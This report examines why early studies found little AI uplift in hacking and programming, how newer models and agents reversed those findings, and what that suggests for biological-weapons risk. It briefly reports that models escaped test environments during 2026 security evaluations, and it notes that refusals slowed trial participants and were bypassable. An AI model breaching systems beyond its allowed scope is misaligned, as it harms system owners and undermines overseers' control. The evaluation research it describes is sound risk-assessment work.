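# Early findings that AI gave little help, their later reversal, and what this implies for biology

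## The argument, and what "null" and "reversed" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain technical subjects, write computer programs and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers have therefore spent several years trying to measure whether the models help people break into computer systems, or take steps towards a biological weapon, when those people could not do so without AI.

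In several early studies of hacking and programming, people with a chatbot (an AI model that answers questions while a person does the work) did little better than people without one, and sometimes did worse. Newer models later proved clearly capable of much of the same work. The evidence that AI helps with hands-on work in biology is still weak, and researchers disagree about whether biology will follow the same pattern.

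### The argument in premises

The case for expecting a change in biology goes like this:

1. Early studies in several fields found that AI gave people little or no measurable help.
2. Later models reversed those findings within a year or two.
3. The weak results in biology are of the same kind.
4. So later models will probably reverse the results in biology too, and soon.

Forecasters call this reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case.

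The plainest published version of the argument is *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness. It cites the precedent of Claude Mythos, a model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws surprised policymakers in 2026, and predicts that "the same story will unfold in biology". As support, it points to rising scores on biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for models. This argument differs somewhat from the four premises because it doesn't depend on a history of failed studies. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gives a more cautious version that is closer to premise 3. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They reviewed the chat transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial, found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models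 no longer make, and concluded that future trials could find more benefit.

Sceptics reply that hacking and programming happen inside computers, whereas biology also requires manual work, materials and time for living things to grow, so a more capable model removes only some of the obstacles. The blog essay *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* calls this a "massive friction gap" between the two kinds of risk, and doubts that AI will make cells divide any faster in the next ten years. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology adds that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, compared with a huge number of failed and successful cyberattacks, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has stopped people.

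The two camps agree on more than this suggests. SecureBio grants that harm in biology requires physical execution, which means getting the materials, using the equipment and following the protocols. Sceptics can accept that models will keep improving at answering biology questions. They disagree about premise 3, and in particular the words "of the same kind". A novice with an AI model who fails in a laboratory may have failed because the advice was wrong, in which case better models should help. Or the advice may have been fine and the novice may have carried it out badly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that people read the 2025 trial in both ways. Some took it as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a mentor), and others as proof only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.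 People also dispute whether tacit knowledge is a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

Premises 1 and 2 are weakened by selection. A confident claim that AI can't do something gets written up widely if it proves wrong a year later, while a field in which AI was little use in 2023 and still is gets no coverage. One commenter under the forum post *Bio-risk and AI* proposed the opposite reference class. The commenter wrote that the prediction that AI will affect some field less over five to ten years than its proponents suggest "seems to have a good track record", and asked why biology should be different. The commenter named autonomous vehicles as the standout example and then asked whether there were others, which suggests that no one had counted carefully. Both reference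 classes are loose, and tightening them requires asking what each old result measured and exactly what changed when a later one contradicted it.

### Uplift and the trials that measure it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. A model that teaches someone a procedure gives no uplift if the same procedure is on the first page of a web search, and this was the main reason for early scepticism about AI and biological weapons. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models add much to what people could already do with internet access. It describes later results as mixed, with larger gains in analysis on a computer than in physical laboratory work.

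Some researchers use a stricter definition. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) counts "real uplift" only when an AI system enables an untrained person to perform a complex technical task competently. The same result can count as uplift under one definition but not the other. If AI raises the share of novices who finish a task from 2% to 4%, it has doubled their success rate, yet 96% of them still cannot do the task. This report uses the looser definition, which is more common, but when a source reports "no real uplift", it is worth checking which definition the writer meant.

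The standard method is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign some to use the AI and the rest (the control group) to use the alternative, and compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups should match on average in talent, patience and other traits, including those nobody recorded. These trials take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compared an unreleased model against internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, invited over 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000, vetted them by hand and ended with 527 usable red teams, meaning testers who play the attacker. It also tried to spread earlier experience with language models evenly across its three groups.

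That last precaution matters because a trial measures the model and its user together. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point about the laboratory trial it helped to run, in which 40% of the people with AI never showed the model a picture of their work. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar point from interviews with 16 people who had experience of such trials. One interviewee expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, but possibly a good deal in the same person after six months of practice, so a null result can reverse even if the model stays the same.

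Interviewees described other ways a trial can mislead, several of which shrink the measured effect. People in the internet-only group can cheat, since chatbots are easier to get than experimental drugs. A company can update its model partway through the trial, so that it starts refusing requests it used to answer. Researchers can only study a few of the routes to a goal, and AI may help with a route they left out. At least one problem can instead inflate the effect, because participants know whether they have the AI, and their expectations of it may change how they perform. Trials also use students and professionals to stand in for criminals, since researchers can't recruit people with criminals' motives.

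### Why a real effect can vanish

Even a perfectly run trial can miss a real effect. Suppose a trial has 80 people in each group and, unknown to the researchers, AI doubles the share of people who can do the task, from 10% to 20%.

Suppose luck favours neither side, so that 8 people succeed without AI and 16 with it. The observed difference is 10 percentage points. How far could chance have moved that figure? The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is

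√(0.10 × 0.90 / 80 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 80) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated trials, would capture the true value 95% of the time. Here it runs from about −1 to +21 points. Because this range just includes zero, the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention. The researchers therefore report that AI made no significant difference, although their data match the true doubling exactly. They would have needed 17 or 18 successes in the AI group to report a significant difference.

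Statistical power is the chance that a trial reaches significance when an effect of a given size is real. For this trial it is about 42%. A true doubling would show up roughly four times in ten, and the other six times the trial would enter the literature as a null result. (An exact test, a stricter method that suits small numbers, lowers the figure to about a third.) Power depends heavily on the size of the groups, the size of the effect and how often people succeed unaided:

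| People per group | True success without AI | True success with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 80 | 10% | 30% | 89% |
| 80 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 55 | 10% | 20% | 31% |
| 200 | 10% | 20% | 80% |

The row with 55 people per group is based on the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, which had a median of 110 participants. Many of those studies measured an outcome such as a score or a time, where differences are easier to detect than in rare successes at a hard task, so their power will have been higher than 31%. But dangerous tasks tend to be hard, so few people in either group succeed at them.

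If a person starts with even odds between "AI does nothing" and "AI doubles success", a null result from the invented trial should move them only to about 62 to 38 in favor of "AI does nothing". This is because the trial would give a non-significant result 95% of the time if AI does nothing and 58% of the time if it doubles success. The same result is much stronger evidence against a tripling, and moves even odds to roughly nine to one in favor of no effect. Small trials can make very large effects unlikely while leaving moderate ones open, and for biological weapons a moderate effect could still matter.

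### Four kinds of null

A null result is a study's failure to find a clear effect or capability, either because none exists or because the study could not detect it. People also use the term loosely for expert opinion. Premise 1 groups together four things that take very different amounts of evidence to overturn.

The invented trial produced a wide confidence interval that included zero, from −1 to +21 points. The laboratory trial in biology had a similarly uncertain result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate with AI that was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with both a fourfold drop and more than a doubling. The paper also reported, from a calculation made after the trial, about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.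 A later study with a clear positive result therefore need not contradict the earlier one. If a second invented trial found a gain of 15 points, that would fall within the first trial's interval. Newspapers would call it a reversal, but it might only be a better measurement of an effect that was there all along.

A narrow interval around zero is much stronger evidence. It rules out any effect large enough to matter for that model, those people and that task. But estimating the difference to within 2 percentage points either way, at a success rate of 10%, takes about 1,700 people per group, and only three of the sixteen studies in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had more than 1,000 participants in total. If a later study reverses a narrow null, the model, the tools around it or the skill of its users must have changed. Such a reversal would be good evidence for premise 2, but, as one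 of the interviewees warned, it would provide no evidence about routes that the original study left out.

A near-zero benchmark score comes from a test with no human participants, in which researchers give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. A score of zero shows that the model could not do those tasks alone with the instructions and tools it had in that test. It is poor evidence of how far the model is from success, because the chance of failure adds up over the steps of a long task. Steady improvement on each step can therefore leave the score near zero for a while and then raise it sharply. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it finishes about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%.

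Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* applies the same multiplication to people in a laboratory. The chance of finishing a series of tasks is the product of the chances for each. In these terms, the sceptics' case is that if nine of the ten steps depend on knowledge, and the tenth depends on manual skill and succeeds one time in twenty, then perfect advice on the nine still leaves the chance of finishing at 5%. The tenth step is a physical bottleneck, meaning a step limited by hands, equipment, materials or the speed of living things rather than by information. The two sides disagree mostly about whether such a step stays at one in twenty when a model can diagnose each failure, which is an empirical question.

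Benchmarks also become less informative when models score near the top. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks they think bear most on real risk. A high score on a saturated benchmark is weak evidence of how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory, much as a score of zero was weak evidence of how the next model would perform.

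The weakest null is an expert's judgement that models lack some ability, because it records a belief rather than a measurement. Such judgements can underestimate or overestimate models. Before the results of the laboratory trial in biology came out, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* project asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records what the trial would show. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%, but the trial found no such effect, so expert opinion doesn't always lag behind the models. Companies' own risk assessments are also judgements, though better informed. Transformer describes how, in about a year, AI companies became much more open to the possibility that their models pose a biological threat, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, admitted it was "not sure"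 how uplift in an evaluation carries over to the real world. These changes of mind may well be right, but they should count as reversals in premise 2 only if a measurement supports them.

### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a later measurement on the same question that shows a clear effect or capability where an earlier one did not. The clearest case is the same test repeated with a newer model. If the tasks, scoring and tools stay fixed, and the answers have not leaked into the newer model's training data, the difference must come from the model. Such a repeat is easy with benchmarks. It is nearly impossible in trials with people, as several practitioners complained in the interviews, because it needs new volunteers, and those recruited six months later are more used to AI. New models also come out while a trial is running. METR counted four launches of frontier models during the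 eight weeks of the biology trial. It proposes running trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests still mean what people take them to mean.

When power is low, repeating a trial exactly can make AI seem to have gone from useless to useful purely by chance. If the invented trial were run twice with the same model, the chance of a null result followed by a significant one would be 0.58 × 0.42, or about 24%. Assessing a reversal therefore requires checking both how strong the new result is and whether the old trial could have detected the same effect.

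Repeating only part of a test is still useful, and Rodriguez and colleagues did this with the biology trial. They took decisions that participants had made on a computer with the model's advice, and compared the advice of mid-2025 models with that of 2026 models. An improvement there shows that one cause of failure has gone, but not how many more people would now finish the work.

A looser and more common kind of reversal comes from a new test of the same question, in which a second group of researchers uses its own tasks, volunteers and control group. A clear positive result is good evidence that the effect exists now, but much weaker evidence that it is new, since an easier task or more practised users could have produced it with the old model. A change of test can also strengthen the conclusion. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security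 Institute (AISI), describes tracking hacking ability since 2023 with increasingly difficult evaluations. When newer models do well on harder tests than the ones older models failed, the improvement can't be explained by the test getting easier.

The last kind of reversal changes the question from whether AI helps a person to whether AI can do the task alone. The clearest example is in hacking, where *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents solved the same challenges that people with 2025 chatbots had mostly failed. An agent is an AI model that carries out many steps itself with tools such as a command line. Strictly, this result doesn't measure uplift, because there is no second group of people to compare with. It also doesn't show that the earlier null was mistaken, since the people with chatbots did struggle.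 It shows that their struggle had stopped mattering, because if a person only has to install a program and type a request, success no longer depends on the skill that the earlier trial measured.

This kind of reversal is the most consequential for risk and the hardest to carry over to biology. An agent can break into a computer by itself, but even if it plans an experiment perfectly, a person or machine still has to do the experiment. Findings about in silico work, which is done only on a computer, can reverse just as those about hacking did. In a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material, the same reversal would need automated equipment that an agent can run from start to finish. Without that equipment, evidence for a reversal in wet-lab work has to come from people who succeed at the bench with a model's help.

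## Cyber offence: tasks that people with AI failed in 2025 and agents solved in 2026

Hacking offers an unusually clean comparison because one research group gave the same challenges to people with chatbots and, a few months later, to an agent. In an earlier, smaller trial at Meta, AI made little difference.

### Meta's trial in 2024

Meta ran the trial while preparing to release its Llama 3 405B model. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which means attacking computer systems, usually to test them. The other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer had an hour to break into a practice system using search engines but no AI model, then an hour to break into a different system of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack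 each person finished, from surveying the network to gaining higher-level access.

The novices finished 22% more phases with Llama and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts finished 6% fewer. Neither difference in phases was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of either challenge. One expert was glad to learn that the AI was as bad at such machines as they were.

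This null result is weak evidence against a moderate effect. Wan and colleagues warn that success varied so much from person to person that the trial could have detected only large effects. The trial also had no random assignment. Everyone worked without Llama first, so practice may have improved their results in the second hour, when they had it. Other problems may have lowered those results. Some second sessions overran into people's meetings, and some volunteers waited for long answers to finish because they wanted complete output for the observers. Given these limitations, the result is compatible with a real gain of 22% for novices.

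The results were clearer when Llama worked alone. In 85 runs, the researchers let it issue commands from one machine and told it to carry out the phases of a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) on a Windows server. It mapped the network competently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The researchers did not try more elaborate prompts or agent software, and they acknowledged that other people might do better with them.

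They also gave three reasons why models still did no better than ordinary tools at finding flaws in real software. Models reasoned poorly about programs, real programs were too long for a model to take in at once, and the work needed many steps with feedback from other tools. All three were weaknesses of the models and the software around them rather than physical bottlenecks.

### RAND's trial with the models of 2025

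The next trial was larger and used much stronger models. AISI commissioned it from RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. They attempted three "attack chains", each a series of tasks making up a complete attack. The chains were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The AI group used chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

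Almost nobody finished the harder chains in the eight hours allowed, with or without AI. When nearly everyone in both groups fails, a trial provides little information about the size of the uplift. The chatbots were not enough to get these participants to the end, so the result is closer to a near-zero benchmark score than to a finding that AI had no effect.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants by 5. RAND describes its estimates for completing whole chains as generally insignificant, and it is easy to see why a gain of 18 points might be. Suppose that novices were half of the participants, or about 39 in each group, and that 20% of them finished without AI and 38% with it. (These rates are invented. Only the gap between them comes from the trial.) The standard error of the difference is then

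√(0.20 × 0.80 / 39 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 39) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +38 points. The true effect could be nothing, or AI could have nearly tripled the success rate. Comparing the novices with the technical participants is harder still, since chance affects both figures. On similar assumptions the standard error of the 13-point gap between them is around 15 points. The idea that AI helps beginners most is plausible, and Aguirre and colleagues note that studies in other fields have found the same, but this trial can't establish it.

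Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given beginners enough basic skill and motivation to get started, without making them much better at every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither speedup was statistically significant.

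Refusals also slowed down the people with AI. Half of them had a model decline to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. That is appropriate for testing what an ordinary customer can do with a public chatbot, but it may understate what the same models could do for someone who knows how to get round the refusals.

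### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, running on two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. The researchers gave it plain instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process had hung.

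In at least one case, a model found and built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Some of the times may therefore make the models look slightly faster than they were, but this doesn't explain how the first model made its progress.

The retest shows a reversal in capability, because an AI system now completed the same tasks. It does not repeat the human trial, because three things changed at once. The models were newer, they worked as agents, so nobody had to enter commands and ask why they had failed, and the users were the researchers rather than a random sample of novices. A real repeat would recruit new volunteers and give some of them Claude Code. It would also need a group using the 4.6 models as ordinary chatbots, and ideally one using the 2025 models as agents, to separate the effects of the newer models from those of the agent.

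Still, almost everyone without AI failed the harder chains, so the agent's uplift on them must be very large unless novices cannot operate it. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical users may find installing Claude Code daunting, but they think this barrier is falling, partly because chatbots can explain the steps.

NeuroGrid, a hacking competition hosted by Hack The Box, offers mixed evidence on whether such tools help beginners much or mostly multiply the abilities of experts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision, over 72 hours and 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among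 the top 5%, and the best human-only team solved more than the best AI team. AI teams as a whole were slightly slower, but the top ones were several times faster than their human-only counterparts.

So AI seems to have helped weaker teams solve more tasks and strong teams work faster on tasks they could already solve. The data can't confirm this, because teams chose whether to enter with an agent, and those who can set one up are probably not typical beginners. But the pattern in solve rates is in the same direction as RAND's result of 18 points against 5.

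### Scores on fixed sets of tasks

Benchmarks that stay the same while models change show the same shift at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the retest result was specific to one set of challenges.

The best-known benchmark is Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the top score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models were still below 25% in late 2024, and the big gains came in the second half of 2025.

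Solutions to public tasks can leak into a model's training data, and some older Cybench scores fell after being corrected for this. Irregular therefore also keeps private tasks, written by experts and designed not to overlap with public ones. The hard ones require finding several flaws and combining them into a working attack. Models scored near zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise. But Irregular averaged the results over whichever models were best at the time, and the agent software also changed, so the rise reflects both better models and better tools. This distinction hardly matters for judging risk, since attackers can use both.

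While volunteers in RAND's trial were struggling with chatbots from August 2025 or earlier, the newest models went from failing nearly all of Irregular's hard tasks to solving most of them. By the time the trial ended in January, its results applied to an earlier generation of models.

Success rates on AISI's own tasks rose more smoothly and over a longer period. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. A model also first completed an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience, in 2025. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

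Irregular made clear in late 2025 that high scores on separate tasks did not mean models could carry out a whole attack. Models could often write the right command or suggest a sensible next step, but they lost track of the network, drifted away from the goal and didn't know what to try when a path was blocked. The company attributed all these failures to an inability to keep up the cycle of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it. It said it was cautious about treating this as a stable limit, and later results justified that caution.

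### How fast the tasks got longer

AISI tracks progress using time horizons. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

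Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, got a similar result. It tested models against ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 9.8 months, so Lyptus also found an acceleration.

These estimates are rough. AISI timed experts on only about a third of its tasks and relied on their guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. By spring 2026, the larger problem was that the tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to processing 2.5 million tokens (the word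 fragments that models read and write). Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

Saturated tests understate how fast models are improving, because they can't measure ability above their ceiling. Critics often cite saturation as a reason to distrust high scores, which is reasonable when judging how a model would fare against a real company.

### The test networks

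AISI had meanwhile built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. They test what Irregular had found missing in 2025. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. Opus 4.6, which had easily solved RAND's challenges, completed 16 steps on average.

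| Test network | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
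| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs each, two equally good models could easily finish three and six times by luck. But a long chain of steps also magnifies small improvements. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six.

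AISI was cautious about its April result because the test networks had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The test showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. Sperisen and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own retest and called for tests with active defenders.

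Others thought Mythos was overhyped. Anthropic had restricted the model to a small group of companies on safety grounds, and some critics dismissed this as publicity. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence and splits the question in two. For exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

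Epoch AI was much less sure about gains in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes tests by the security firm XBOW, which considered the model a major advance but noted that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

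This affects how Mythos works as a precedent for biology. Mythos surprised policymakers, but if Epoch AI is right, it arrived about seven months ahead of the existing trend, which would have produced a similar model around November 2026. Hacking ability was already rising fast on many tests, and anyone following them had good reason to expect such a model before long.

Earlier tests had not shown whether models could succeed against a network with proper security. AISI spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. It had many of the protections that security experts recommend and, unlike the earlier networks, no planted way in. A model started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research department's systems.

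On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate much below 75% unlikely. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

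AISI describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier networks. A year earlier, Irregular had said that models could not sustain a very similar cycle.

AISI listed several limits of the test. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This mistake probably saved them some work, but it can't have made the task easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

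The objection about defenders is weaker now, but it still partly holds. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and ready to remove them. Some evidence suggests that an active defender would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, which is the skill that an active defender tests most directly. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

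Models have meanwhile continued to saturate the tests. In June, Epoch AI welcomed ExploitBench as one of the new benchmarks that could still tell strong models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched later that year, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

### From capability to attacks

If models have become this good, there should be more successful attacks by now. For much of 2026 there was little sign of them.

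Software makers and researchers found far more flaws than before, but attackers used few of them. In July the security firm VulnCheck estimated that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, and one of its researchers said AI was so far helping the people who look for flaws more than the people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that companies were issuing security updates at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

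Even if the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit stays small and steady, the number exploited rises as disclosures rise. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures went from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months Google counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited, against 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning known flaws into working attacks, and said AI may have helped them do so. They did not see a large number of attacks on previously unknown flaws.

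Criminals do less with models than the models can do in tests, for several ordinary reasons. The strongest models were not on general sale, or came with safeguards that AISI had to switch off for its tests. Defenders got early access to Mythos Preview and used it to fix their software. Criminals also need a motive, a target and a way to make money, and many were doing well enough with stolen passwords. The best-known early case of AI in a real campaign, known as GTG-1002, came to light in late 2025. The attackers were already skilled and used the model to speed up much of the work, but they chose the targets themselves and had to check its output, which sometimes included flaws that did not exist.

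These abilities also extend to real systems. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems outside the test environment, as Martin's September article recounts. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

Official statements then changed within a few weeks. On November 3, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC expected many more incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. On November 24, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements concern different things, since criminals can use AI for attacks they would have made anyway. But the second is the first clear official sign of the harm that the tests had suggested.

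The attacks were unsophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using agent software originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but they were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, which is consistent with Irregular's flat scores on evasion.

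A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organisations to reconsider their risks (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). The rise it had reported in November came from attackers using known weaknesses against organisations that had neglected basic security measures. Zero Energy had most of those measures in place. For now, real networks like it rely on both safeguards on the models and people who notice intruders.

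## Programming: from a measured slowdown to a disputed speed-up

In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Many people cited the result as evidence that AI was less useful than it seemed. Models can now do much longer programming tasks by themselves, but researchers still have no clean measurement of how much they speed programmers up.

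### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and offer to change. They knew this code very well, having on average worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

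The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

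Becker and colleagues measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Because the interval excludes zero, this is a stronger finding than a null result. For these people and these tasks, AI seems to have done harm.

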